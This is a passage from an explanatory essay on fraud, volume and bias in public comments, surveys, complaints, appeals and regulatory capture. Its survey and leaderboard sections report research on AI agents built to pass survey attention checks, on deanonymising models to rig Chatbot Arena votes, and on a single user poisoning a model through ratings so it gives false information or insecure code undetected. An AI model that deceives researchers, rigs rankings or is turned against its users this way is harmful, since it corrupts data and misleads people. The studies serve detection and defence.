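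Other details are harder to explain. Takemura reports that one email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. Several messages came from a single CiviClick address under different names, although a company that forwards emails for willing senders could produce the same pattern. In North Carolina, two county commissioners answered emails that CiviClick had sent in support of a gas pipeline, and found that the supposed senders did not know what the commissioners were talking about. This evidence justifies an investigation, but it does not establish that most of the 20,000 emails were false. As of mid-March 2026, no law enforcement agency had opened a formal investigation.

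It is also unclear whether the emails decided the vote. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced it, and a single changed vote would have produced a tie. But the board also faced other pressure. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that about 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about costs, and that a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue if the board penalised gas appliances. Almost 40 local governments opposed the rules too, according to Matt Klink, the consultant who ran the email campaign.

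Klink did not answer when the Los Angeles Times asked who had paid him. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the parent company of the gas utility that fought the rules. The firm has more than 100 clients, so this connection is not evidence that Sempra paid, though it is a reason to ask Sempra about the campaign.

More is known about the money behind a similar campaign against a San Francisco Bay Area rule phasing out gas water heaters. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that a software company sent at least 85 letters to the air regulator and that the Bay Area Council, a business group, paid the company. Ten people whose names were on such letters told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had not sent them. Chevron gave the Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, but neither organisation has said what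 the money was for. The Chronicle published its story in March, before that quarter began, so the donation does not prove that Chevron paid for those letters.

### A counter that anyone could raise

Until September 2026, anyone could inflate the comment count on regulations.gov, the website where most US agencies collect comments, without inventing commenters. When people attached a file, the form asked whether it contained comments from more than one person and, if so, how many. They could enter any number up to 999,999, and the site added it to the public total. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (2026), Christopher Marcum and Abigail Haddad describe testing this on a land management proposal, where the total rose from 310 to over a million by the next day.

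The question made sense because ACUS had suggested in 2021 that campaigns submit one comment with many signatures instead of thousands of copies, and a count of submissions would miss those signatures. But nobody checked the number people typed in.

The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question on 4 September 2026 and reworded the description of the total six days later. It did not correct the old figures. The site still lists 496,606 comments received and 164,654 posted for one proposal on federal grants, which journalists had reported as drawing 500,000 comments. For a technical order about one model of Airbus aircraft, it lists 656,575 received and four posted. Marcum and Haddad cannot prove that anyone inflated that figure, but they know of no other explanation. A gap between comments received and posted is not always suspicious, since some agencies post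 one copy of a form letter to represent thousands.

### False answers in AI surveys, rankings and ratings

Much of the fraud on paid survey panels comes from people rather than software. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes people abroad who buy survey accounts and pretend to be eligible. But in 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that kept a consistent persona and passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions designed to catch careless or automated answers. He calculated that 10 to 52 false answers would have been enough to change which candidate led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US election.

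Westwood proved that such agents can work but did not show that they are common. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) measured how common they are. They gave twelve detection tests to 211 people who took a survey in person, and to several AI agents. Some tests were useless because at least 16% of the people failed them. Others caught hardly any agents. Five worked well, including one that analyses how a respondent types. Only 2.4% of the in-person respondents failed any of these.

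On seven online survey platforms, the share of respondents who failed at least one of the five tests ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. If the tests catch every agent, and real people fail as often online as in person, about 4% of Prolific's respondents and 40% of Mechanical Turk's were agents. The true figures may be lower, since people who look up or paste in answers can fail too. Respondents from Mechanical Turk rated using AI to fill in surveys as much more ethical than the in-person group did, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers removed everyone who had failed a test.

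Prolific has tested its own detector with similar success. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. The study's lead author works for Prolific, and because the test included only 124 surveys from people, the detector could still wrongly flag about one in forty.

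One agent in Zhang and colleagues' study was never caught, and its designer knew all the tests in advance. The researchers are reassured that each survey cost the agent $6.23 to complete and paid only $1. That loss would deter people who fill in surveys for money, but it is much less of a deterrent to somebody who wants to change the result. At that price, 52 false answers would cost $324, although the attacker would also need to know the tests and get that many accounts into the sample.

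Real participants can also have AI write their answers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question, though some may have had innocent reasons. Identity checks would pass these participants, because they are real people who consented and answered once. Whether AI-written answers matter depends on what the input is for. Somebody who sends an agency a letter drafted by a chatbot has endorsed it, just as the nurse endorsed her union's letter, but a chatbot's answer to a question about a participant's own experience tells researchers nothing about that experience.

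Public leaderboards that rank AI models by votes face false-identity attacks too. On Chatbot Arena, the best known, visitors see answers from two models and pick the better one. The models are unnamed, which is meant to stop people from voting for a favourite company. Yangsibo Huang, Milad Nasr and colleagues found in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) that they could still identify the model behind an answer more than 95% of the time. In a simulation, roughly a thousand dishonest votes were enough to change the ranking. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Rui Min and colleagues (2025) changed it by adding only hundreds of votes to about 1.7 million real ones. Both teams worked offline, so they showed that the ranking was vulnerable, not that anyone had rigged it. Chatbot Arena already limited how fast people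 could vote, and after working with Huang's team it began adding logins and further checks for bots.

Rating buttons can do more lasting harm, because companies may train models on the ratings. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that a single user with no special access could make a model give false information or insecure code to everyone, just by using it and rating its answers. They tested small, freely available models in a laboratory, whereas the developer of a commercial product might filter the ratings before training on them. The altered models did about as well as before on a general knowledge test, so a developer who ran only that kind of test would not notice the change. The result is a good reason for developers not to assume, as they often do, that thousands of honest ratings will drown out a few malicious ones.

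### What the defences cost honest participants

An operator can check that a participant is human, that a person of that name exists, or that this person sent the answer. CAPTCHAs, automatic tests that tell people from software, check only the first. Comparing names with a register catches invented people, but it would have missed most of the broadband industry's false comments, which used real names. To confirm that people consented, the operator has to contact them using details that did not come from the comment, for example by writing to their registered address.

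Stricter checks turn away more honest people. England first required photo identification at polling stations in May 2023. The Electoral Commission estimated that at least 14,000 people, or 0.25% of those who tried to vote in person, went home without voting because they lacked it, and others presumably didn't go to the polling station at all. The same requirement would probably put off a larger share of people who want to comment on a regulation, since most care less about commenting than about voting. It would also discourage anyone with a reason to stay anonymous, such as an employee who wants to criticise her own industry.

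These losses can distort a count as much as fraud does. Suppose 500 boat owners comment on the coastal closure, 400 of them against it, and somebody adds 25 false comments in favour. Measured opposition falls from 80% to 76%. The agency then requires a scan of each owner's licence, which removes all the false comments but deters 100 opponents who work at sea and have no scanner. Measured opposition is now 75%. ACUS recommended CAPTCHAs in 2021 but did not ask agencies to make commenters prove who they are, which seems right for a process meant to gather information. A binding vote needs stronger checks, because each false vote cancels out a real one.

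Rate limits, which cap how much one account or internet address can submit, are cheap and work well against one person answering many times. Limits per address also block people who share a connection, such as library users or residents of a care home. Limits per account avoid this but only slow down an attacker who can open new accounts. Regulations.gov gives organisations that submit many comments a separate way to submit them, which requires them to identify themselves, so that a union's comments are not mistaken for an attack. For ratings, a developer can accept everything a user sends but cap how much one account counts towards training. An enthusiast who rates hundreds of answers honestly would lose some influence, which is an acceptable loss. Limits on complaints are harder to justify, since each complainant has a case of their own.

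Software that groups identical comments saves staff from reading the same letter thousands of times. ACUS recommends that agencies use it, and says they may post a single example of each letter online as long as the published total includes all the copies. People who signed a form letter may look for their own copy and conclude that the agency threw it away, so ACUS also asks agencies to explain how signers can confirm that it arrived. Duplicate detection is becoming less useful for detecting fraud. Investigators spotted more than a million false net neutrality comments because hundreds of thousands were oddly similar, but AI can now word every letter differently. CiviClick advertises custom letters as an alternative to form letters. Duplicate detection will therefore find honest campaigns that send identical text more easily than dishonest campaigns that vary their wording.

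Spot checks work whatever the wording, provided the sample is large enough and most people in it reply. To estimate the share of unauthorised emails to within 10 percentage points, the Southern California agency needed about 96 replies. At the response rate it got, it would have had to contact some 3,300 people, and 97% of them would still not have replied. It would do better to pick 100 emails at random and keep trying to reach every sender by email, post and telephone. If staff reached 80 of them and eight denied writing, between 8% and 28% of the sample would be unauthorised, depending on the 20 people they could not reach. That range is wide, but it would rule out the claims that nearly all the emails were false or that all were genuine.

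The agency should make these checks within days, before people can plausibly forget. People can feel accused when a government office calls about a letter they wrote, so the comment form should warn everyone that staff check a random sample. Staff should check comments on both sides, because investigating only the critics of the agency's proposals would give people a good reason not to criticise them.

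ACUS also recommends letting people report comments filed falsely in their names and ask to have them removed. This places no burden on honest participants, but it catches few false comments because few people search government websites for their own names.

GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) reports that California's governor signed a law in September 2026 that excludes AI systems from the meaning of "person" in the state's rules on public participation and access to records. California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1159* (2026) quotes the bill's author, who cited the air-rule emails as AI-generated. CiviClick denies that they were, and if the company is telling the truth, the law would not have applied to them. Using a person's name without her consent is equally dishonest whether a human or a machine wrote the letter. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties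 group, feared that officials would dismiss unwelcome comments by claiming that a machine had sent them. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed an amendment to protect people's right to use AI for help with their own comments.

### Reading comments as reasons

False names matter much less if nobody counts the comments. Pierce argues that mass comments, computer-generated comments and false names all have one cause, the mistaken belief that a comment period is a vote. Campaigns would stop paying for volume if they knew it had no effect. Marcum and Paine (2026) note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that US law does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive, which largely supports his view. Few campaigns seem to know this, since comments published on regulations.gov rose from about 46,000 a year in 2000–2007 to 1.5 million a year in 2016–2025,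 with a small number of proposals attracting most of them.

Mendelson agrees that a comment period is not a vote, but she thinks agencies should still consider what ordinary people want. Some decisions depend on values as well as facts, such as how much weight to give the dignity of wheelchair users when deciding where accessible toilets must be. If agencies read only data and legal argument, they would ignore people who can say only that a rule matters to them, while companies can pay for both. She suggests that agencies treat a large volume of comments as a warning sign and find out who objects and how strongly.

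Her suggestion is sound as long as the agency does not treat the number of emails as a measure of what residents want. If 20,000 emails arrive, the agency can read the arguments in them and commission a random survey to measure how many residents agree. The survey costs money but requires nothing more from the people who wrote. Elected board members are harder to protect because they will notice a large volume of emails whatever the law says. Staff can at least tell them how many different arguments the emails contain and what share of the senders have been verified.

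ACUS avoided this dispute in 2021 by stating that its recommendations did not address how much the number of comments should matter. It is now studying how agencies process comments, including their use of AI, according to Yale Journal on Regulation's *ACUS Update* (2026). The Legal 500's *The Administrative Conference Of The United States Seeks Input* (2026) reports that ACUS asked for the public's views on 26 October 2026. Its members will not discuss the results before December 2027.

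### When AI summarises the comments

Comments can serve as reasons only if somebody reads them, and governments have begun to use AI for much of that reading. Canada's consultation on its national AI strategy in 2025–26 drew about 64,600 responses from 11,383 people. The government used several language models to sort the responses, and staff reviewed the results at several stages. *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) compared the official summaries on two topics, education and trust, with 5,253 answers in English.

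Each summary had six sentences. Mahajan used software that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, and scored each answer by its closeness to the nearest sentence in the summary. The average score on education was 0.51, where 1 would be a perfect match. Mahajan then replaced the six sentences with the answers of six randomly chosen participants, repeated this many times, and the average rose to 0.57. The result for trust was similar. By this measure, six random participants represented the rest better than the official summary did. The test is somewhat unfair to the summary, because people's answers probably resemble one another in style as well as in content.

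Mahajan also reports that the summaries effectively excluded 16.9% of participants on education and 15.3% on trust. These figures are weak evidence of the summaries' quality, because Mahajan counts an answer as excluded if its score is more than one standard deviation below the average. When scores follow a bell curve, about 16% of them fall that far below the average however good the summary is.

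Low scores were especially common in some groups of critics. On education, the summary excluded 79% of a group of 173 people who criticised how schools adopt technology, but none of the 335 who wrote about skills for work. On trust, it excluded 88% of the 193 people who distrusted technology companies and their oversight. The pattern is not perfectly consistent, since the summary covered nearly all of another group who were sceptical of AI in education, and half of a group who wanted transparency and regulation fell below the line. The scores may also count an answer as covered by a sentence that contradicts it, if both are about the same subject. Even so, the summaries left out most of two groups that each made up about 7% of participants, and an official who read only the summaries would not have known that these groups existed.

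Any six-sentence summary has to leave things out. An operator can limit the damage by grouping comments by argument and giving each sizeable group a sentence that includes the number of people in it. It can also publish the original comments so that outsiders can repeat Mahajan's test. Staff should then read the comments furthest from anything in the summary, where a missing objection is most likely to be. Mahajan's method picked out 843 such answers, which one person could read in about 28 hours at two minutes each.

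## Handling complaints and appeals

Each complaint or appeal is about a particular decision or event and needs its own answer, so an agency cannot answer them all with one document, as it can with forty thousand comments. An appeals system also fails people who have a good case but don't use it, perhaps because they don't suspect a mistake or lack the time or skill to contest it.

### When few people appeal

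US insurers that sell health plans on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, must report how many claims they deny. In 2024 they denied 19% of claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks, about 85 million in all. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports that patients appealed at least 262,982 of these denials, or 0.3%, and that insurers upheld the denial about two thirds of the time. Patients who lose can often ask for an independent review, but only about 4% of them did, so about 7 of every 100,000 denials were reviewed by anyone outside the company.

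In a 2023 survey by KFF, a health policy research organisation, only 34% of people with marketplace plans knew they could appeal a denied claim to an outside body. But not every unappealed denial is a mistake. A quarter of the reasons insurers gave for denials were administrative, such as a duplicate or incomplete claim, and insurers paid some denied claims after doctors submitted new ones.

The appeals alone are little help in estimating how many denials were wrong. Insurers reversed roughly 90,000 denials on appeal. If nobody else had a good case, about one denial in a thousand was wrong, but if the people who didn't appeal had cases as good as those who did, about one in three was wrong.

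*A Broken Property Tax Appeals System* (Pappas, 2025), by the treasurer of Cook County, Illinois, examined more than two million appeals against property valuations in the county, which includes Chicago. From 2021 to 2023, homeowners contested 46% of valuations in neighbourhoods with a median household income of at least $150,000, but only 11% where it was under $50,000. Owners in richer areas also won more often and got larger reductions. Appealing to the county's review board is free and its staff help with the paperwork, so cost does not explain the gap.

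Some of the gap may be harmless, because in 2021 the assessor lowered many valuations in poorer parts of Chicago, which gave owners there less reason to appeal. But Pappas also found that owners in mostly Black and Latino neighbourhoods appealed less than those in white neighbourhoods with similar incomes. In *The Assessment Gap*, Carlos Avenancio-León and Troup Howard found that Black and Hispanic residents pay 10–13% more property tax for the same public services, partly because they appeal less often and less successfully.

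An appeal can also harm people who don't appeal, because the total amount of tax is largely fixed. Suppose the owners of two identical houses must pay $8,000 between them, and the assessor overvalues both houses by 10%. Each owner still pays $4,000, because the tax is split in proportion to the valuations and these are still equal. If one owner appeals and gets her valuation corrected, she pays $3,810 and her neighbour pays $4,190, so correcting a real error has made the tax less fair.

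In Cook County, appeals raised homeowners' tax bills by nearly 10% in the poorest neighbourhoods and by 5% in the richest. Businesses appealed 64% of the time, compared with 27% for homeowners, according to WTTW News' *Appeals Filed by Cook County Businesses*. Over three years, appeals moved about $1.9 billion in tax from businesses to homeowners.

### When a few people make most of the complaints

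In 2015 Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport received 8,760 noise complaints. Eli Dourado and Raymond Russell reported in *Airport Noise NIMBYism* (2016) that 6,852 of them, or 78%, came from one house, about 19 a day. The Washington Post found a similar pattern in about 1,000 formal challenges to school books from the 2021–22 school year, 60% of which were filed by 11 people.

The total number of complaints shows very little about how many people the noise bothers, even though frequent complainers may be right every time. The house near the airport may well have had 19 loud flights a day overhead, but it is only one household. An airport should therefore publish the number of households that complained next to the number of complaints. It can also give a full answer to the first complaint about a flight path and a short one to the rest.

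Book challenges are harder to group because each is about a different book that school staff may have to read. A school district could limit how many challenges one person can have open at a time. This would delay the most active complainers without refusing to hear them, and leave staff with time for a parent who has a single objection.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US agency, forwards complaints about financial companies to those companies, which normally have 15 days to answer. Its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) reports about 1.66 million complaints in 2023, 3.19 million in 2024 and 6.64 million in 2025. In 2025, 88% were about credit or consumer reporting. Most of these concerned Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, the three large credit bureaus, which keep records of people's debts and repayments for lenders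 and landlords to check.

Fewer people complained than the number of complaints suggests, because someone who finds a false debt on her record can complain about up to four companies in one session, and each complaint counts separately. The CFPB reports that more people are complaining, that they file more complaints at a time and that more of them return to file again. It also attributes the increase to credit repair firms, which charge people to get negative entries removed from their records, and to social media influencers who tell their followers to complain. AI tools can now write and submit complaints too. The CFPB says some of the new businesses dispute accurate entries.

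It is hard to tell how much of the increase is abuse. In 2025 companies returned about 470,000 complaints as suspected fraud, or 8% of those the agency forwarded. But one credit bureau made more than 90% of these returns, and it may have been better at spotting fraud or quicker to allege it. Mondaq's *Consumer Complaint Narratives, Controversial From The Start* points out that the Federal Trade Commission, which also collects consumer complaints, has seen no similar surge. This suggests that credit records did not suddenly become much worse. However, the Commission does not resolve individual complaints, so both honest consumers and credit repair firms have more to gain from complaining to the CFPB.

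The outcomes don't settle the question either. Companies reported that 40% of credit-reporting complaints led to non-monetary relief, such as a corrected record, but the agency later learned that they had used different definitions of relief. The news organisation ProPublica found that Experian resolved nearly 20% of complaints in the consumer's favour in 2024 and under 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate had roughly halved by October 2025, but Equifax's did not fall in the same way. Equifax had accepted a binding order to improve how it handles disputes in January 2025, days before the Trump administration took office.

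TransUnion attributes its decline in relief to a new process for third-party complaints, and Experian says it investigates all legitimate complaints. But credit repair firms and influencers target all three bureaus, so lower-quality complaints would not easily explain why relief fell sharply at one and not at another. Weaker enforcement is a more likely cause, since the CFPB froze investigations and dropped cases in 2025, including one against TransUnion.

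In February 2026 the agency added notices that people must click through before they complain. These warn that companies may ignore a credit-reporting complaint from anyone who has not first disputed the error with the credit bureau. ProPublica reports that the notices appeared a week after the agency received a letter from the credit bureaus' lobbying group. In June the agency began requiring people who create online accounts to verify an email address and a mobile number. It also plans to check postal addresses and is considering letting companies send back complaints from people who seem to be abusing the process.

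The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, objected that the agency had not given evidence of widespread abuse or explained how it would distinguish abuse from a genuine complaint. In *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three*, the NCLC also said that people see the warnings even when they want to complain about a mortgage. Advocates and legal experts told Money that no law stops people from going to the CFPB first.

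Asking people to try the company first is reasonable, because the company can usually correct a mistake fastest. But consumers said they had already done so in 88% of the credit-reporting complaints that companies answered in 2025, although the companies' own figures differ. The identity check should stop some complaints from invented people. It will do less to stop complaints from credit repair firms, whose clients are often real people with phones, and it shuts out anyone without a mobile phone.

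Checks on who sent a complaint can also reject the people they are meant to protect. Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, found her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan on her credit record. She disputed it twice with the credit bureaus and then complained to the CFPB, but all three bureaus said the debt was hers. When she tried again by certified mail, enclosing a letter from the loan's manager confirming that she was not responsible, TransUnion replied that it did not believe the request came from her. She sued all three bureaus in January 2026.

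In August 2026 the CFPB stopped publishing consumers' own accounts of their complaints, which it had published with their consent for more than a decade. It called these narratives a "less-than-representative sample of one-sided experiences". That is a good reason not to use them to estimate how many customers a company mistreats, but their main value was revealing problems that nobody had thought to look for. ProPublica's *The Federal Agency That’s Supposed to Protect Consumers* describes how complaints helped its reporters find a Wisconsin lender that charged annual rates of around 600%. The lender's owners later agreed to stop lending in Minnesota and to forgive the loans of borrowers there.

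One campaigner quoted in NCLC's *Trump Administration Removes Consumer Reports from Public Database* argued that publication also pressured companies to fix problems. The agency still collects the narratives, and people can request them under freedom of information law. But it no longer asks complainants for permission to publish, so a later administration could not simply restore the missing narratives.

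On 1 December 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*. The report found that staff at the bureau (CFPB) had shrunk by almost 40% between January 2025 and July 2026. According to FedScoop's *CFPB dodges GAO questions about data reliability, complaint database*, the CFPB did not answer the auditors' routine questions about its complaint data, and the auditors could not verify the CFPB's claims of abuse. They concluded that the data were reliable enough to show trends in the number and types of complaints sent to companies. The CFPB's general counsel called the criticism misleading.

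The auditors' conclusion does not refute the agency's claims about abuse, because even a reliable count of complaints does not measure how many wrongs occurred. The report does suggest that the new barriers have not solved the volume problem. The CFPB sent companies almost 5.4 million complaints in the first nine months of 2026, about as many as FedScoop gives for all of 2025.

### Effort as a filter

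Writing an appeal takes effort, which discourages people with weak cases and people with little time or skill. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies 1,000 claims and rightly denies 9,000, and each claim is worth $200 to the patient. An appeal has an 80% chance of success if the denial was wrong, so it is worth $160 on average. If the denial was right, the chance is 10% and the appeal is worth $20. Half of the patients in each group can write an appeal in $50 worth of time. The others have less help or find official letters harder, and they need $300 worth of time.

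In this example, 500 people appeal, all with good cases. The effort required deterred everyone with a weak case, but also half of those with good ones. Suppose an AI tool then cuts the cost of appealing to $10 for everyone. All 10,000 patients appeal, including the 500 whom the insurer wrongly denied but who did not appeal before. If the insurer's staff have time to read only 2,000 appeals and choose them at random, they will read about 200 good ones, down from 500.

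AI tools may not help everyone equally. In *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2026) gave homeowners a website with instructions and evidence for a property tax appeal, and gave a random half of them a chatbot as well. The chatbot raised the share who appealed without hiring an agent from 41.4% to 50.5%. It seems to have helped mainly with judgments such as which nearby houses made the best comparison.

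The increase was smaller among homeowners who were less educated, had cheaper homes or belonged to ethnic minorities. These differences were large but imprecise, because the experiment had only 645 households. The households, all in Dallas County, Texas, had responded to one of 45,200 postcards, so they were probably keener to appeal than most. Many people already use such tools without encouragement. A survey described in *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI* found that 40% of Texas homeowners who had appealed on their own had used a general-purpose AI tool such as ChatGPT.

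Operators therefore cannot assume that AI will close the gap in who appeals. They also can no longer treat a long, well-argued letter as a sign that the sender has a strong case or cares a great deal, because a chatbot can write one in seconds.

### What appeals leave out

Appeals can mislead an operator that uses them to judge its general rules. Suppose an automated system wrongly refuses 1,000 applications from a rich district and 1,000 from a poor one, and people appeal at the Cook County rates of 46% and 11%. If every appeal succeeds, the operator will record 460 errors in the rich district and 110 in the poor one. If it relied on those records, it would conclude that the system works four times as well in the poor district.

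The problem gets worse if the operator trains the system on these records and treats every unappealed decision as correct. The training data then contain 890 wrongful refusals from the poor district and 540 from the rich one, all labelled correct. The system learns to approve more applications like those from the rich district and to keep refusing the others. The operator should instead treat the correctness of unappealed decisions as unknown.

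Appeals are also one-sided, because people rarely contest mistakes in their own favour. A homeowner whose house the assessor has undervalued is unlikely to appeal, and so is an applicant who receives a benefit by mistake. A system trained only on successful appeals would therefore become more generous over time, even if it had not been too strict to begin with.

Finding out how common errors are requires reviewing a random sample of decisions, including ones that nobody appealed. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services has done this for Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public health insurance that mainly covers older Americans. A 2018 report found that patients and doctors appealed only about 1% of denials, and that insurers reversed 75% of those. For a 2022 report, reviewers checked a random sample of denials from one week in 2019. They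 found that 13% of refusals to approve care in advance, and 18% of refusals to pay for care already given, were for services that met the rules.

We would estimate that three quarters of denials were wrong if we treated the appeals as typical, or under 1% if we treated not appealing as agreement. Both estimates are far from what the sample found, though the comparison is rough because the two reports cover different years.

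### Comparing remedies

| Remedy | Effect on weak complaints | Effect on people who rarely complain | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refundable fee | Fewer | Puts off those short of money | People must judge their own chances |
| Fee for professional representatives | Fewer sent in bulk | Little, if complaining directly stays free | Representatives may drop small but good cases |
| Simple forms and AI help | More | Some begin to complain | More work for staff |
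| Random review of decisions | None | Finds errors they never reported | Corrects only the cases in the sample |

A refundable deposit can discourage weak appeals, as effort used to, with less harm to people who find writing hard. In the insurance example, suppose an appeal takes $10 worth of time and requires a $15 deposit, refunded if the patient wins. A patient with a weak case can expect to gain $20 but lose $10 in time and an average of $13.50 from the deposit, so appealing isn't worthwhile. A patient with a good case would still gain $147 on average. But some people cannot spare $15, and others with good cases will wrongly expect to lose. An operator that charges a deposit should waive it for people on low incomes.

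The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between financial companies and their customers, has instead charged claims management companies and law firms since April 2025. They pay £250 for each case after their first ten in a year and get £175 back if the customer wins. Customers who complain for themselves pay nothing. This fee suits the CFPB's problem better than a telephone check because it makes mass filing of weak complaints expensive without anyone having to decide which clients are genuine. It would not stop people from using AI to send weak complaints for themselves, and some firms would try to hide their involvement.

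Operators also need a way to deal with people who persistently send baseless complaints. Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to suspend the handling of complaints from people who frequently submit "manifestly unfounded" ones, but only for a reasonable time and after a warning. Platforms must set out their policy in advance and consider the number and share of a person's complaints that were unfounded, as well as the person's intentions where these can be identified. A rule like this would answer some of the advocates' objections to the CFPB's undefined category of abuse.

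Making it easier to complain helps when few people do. Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner (2020), in *My Taxes are Too Darn High*, showed experimentally that the effort of filing affects whether households contest their property tax. In Dallas County, mailing households a step-by-step guide raised the share who appealed by about five percentage points. The notice of a decision is the best place for such help, because it reaches everyone affected. On a good form, people state which decision was wrong, why, and what evidence they have, with the known details already filled in. Short factual answers are quick to check and give less of an advantage to people who write well or have a chatbot write for them.

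Random review is the only one of these remedies that doesn't depend on anyone complaining. It also takes little staff time, because the sample size needed hardly depends on the number of decisions. If an agency refuses 100,000 applications a year and reviewers find mistakes in 40 of 400 refusals chosen at random, the error rate is about 10%, give or take three points. At half an hour per case, the review takes 200 hours. The agency should sample approvals as well as refusals, and take extra cases from groups that seldom appeal. Reviewers should decide each case before they see the original result, because knowing it may sway them.

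Correcting the 40 mistakes would still leave roughly 10,000 people with wrong decisions. If many of the 40 have a common cause, such as a misread form or a badly worded rule, the agency can search its files for similar cases and reopen them without waiting for appeals. People affected by mistakes that don't fit a pattern will still need to appeal.

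## Protecting the rule-change process from capture

When appeals keep revealing the same mistake, the remedy is to change the rule that causes it. But someone often benefits from that rule and may have more reason than anyone else to take part in changing it.

Suppose a rule costs each of a million people $10 and earns each of ten firms $500,000. The public loses $10 million and the firms gain $5 million, a net loss of $5 million. If a campaign to keep the rule costs $200,000, a single firm could pay for it and still gain $300,000. The public could fund an equally large campaign against the rule for 20 cents each. But hardly anybody would pay, because one person's 20 cents wouldn't affect the outcome, and if the campaign succeeded she would save her $10 whether or not she had contributed.

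The economist Mancur Olson made this argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He concluded that large groups rarely organise unless they can force members to contribute or offer them something that outsiders don't get, such as cheap insurance. This applies to businesses too when each has little at stake. If the $5 million went to 10,000 shopkeepers instead of ten firms, each would gain $500 and none would pay for the campaign alone.

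In 1971 George Stigler, another economist, applied similar reasoning to government. He argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, by offering politicians votes and money in return for protection from competitors. His theory explains why capture happens but not why it sometimes ends, as it did for US airlines. For decades the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. In 1978 Congress voted to end these controls, although most large airlines objected and each passenger had little at stake. Politicians had taken up the passengers' cause and made it popular.

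### Where a group can take control

A group that controls the agenda can win without a majority, even when everyone votes honestly. Suppose a third of a club's members rank three options A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A chair who wants A can put B against C first. B wins, and A then beats B. A chair who wants C can start with A against B. A wins, and C then beats A.

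The chair can also keep a proposal from reaching a vote. Yackee's *Ex Parte* (2012) argues that interest groups often influence US regulations before an agency publishes a draft, by shaping what it proposes and by keeping subjects off its agenda. Keeping a subject off the agenda is hard to detect because there are no public comments on a proposal that an agency never makes.

Whoever drafts a rule chooses its exceptions. A rule that companies must delete users' data "where technically feasible" lets the companies decide when it applies, unless someone else judges what is feasible. Whoever interprets a rule after it passes has similar power, since the same ban on abusive language can be used to protect newcomers or to silence critics.

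A narrow majority that controls appointments can make itself permanent. If a committee of nine appoints its own replacements, a majority of five can fill every vacancy with an ally, and the committee becomes unanimous once the other four members have left.

Finally, a group can outlast its opponents. If a proposal has a 20% chance of passing each year, a group that submits it every year for five years has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once, while its opponents have to defeat it every time. If the opponents are volunteers and a fifth of them quit each year, only a third will remain after five years, but a trade association can replace paid staff who leave.

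### Proving capture

People who lose a dispute over rules often say that the other side has captured the process. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a standard for such claims. An accuser should:

- state what the public interest requires, in a way that evidence or argument could refute;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the special interest;
- show that the special interest wanted this and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

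They also require the shift to be consistent or repeated. The emails against California's air rules would not meet this standard even if they had changed the board's vote, because they would have shifted only one decision.

Finding out who benefits from a rule is not enough to show capture. Stigler thought that researchers should infer a law's purpose from its effects, but the economist Roger Noll replied that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. A safety rule may raise some firms' profits by driving out unsafe competitors and still be good for the public.

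Striking quotations can also mislead. In an 1892 letter, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the commission that regulated railways, because the commission would increasingly take the railways' view. Later writers often cited the letter as evidence that the commission was captured. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter contains only a prediction by a potentially interested observer.

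They also distinguish weak capture, which reduces a regulation's benefits to the public, from strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than with no regulation. If lobbying cuts a rule's net benefit from $50 million to $20 million, removing the rule would cost the public another $20 million. If lobbying turns the benefit into a $5 million loss, the public would be better off without the rule, or with a new one.

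Intent is the hardest part of this standard to prove, since lobbyists seldom write down that they are working against the public. Carpenter and Moss accept that they may miss some real cases, but think false accusations are far more common. Their standard is right for accusing someone of capture but too demanding for deciding on precautions. An operator can publish records of its committee's meetings without first proving that anyone has captured the committee.

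### Business influence on US regulations

In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Yackee and Yackee (2006) examined almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 US regulations from 1994 to 2001. Only comments from businesses influenced the final rules, and their influence grew as businesses made up a larger share of the commenters.

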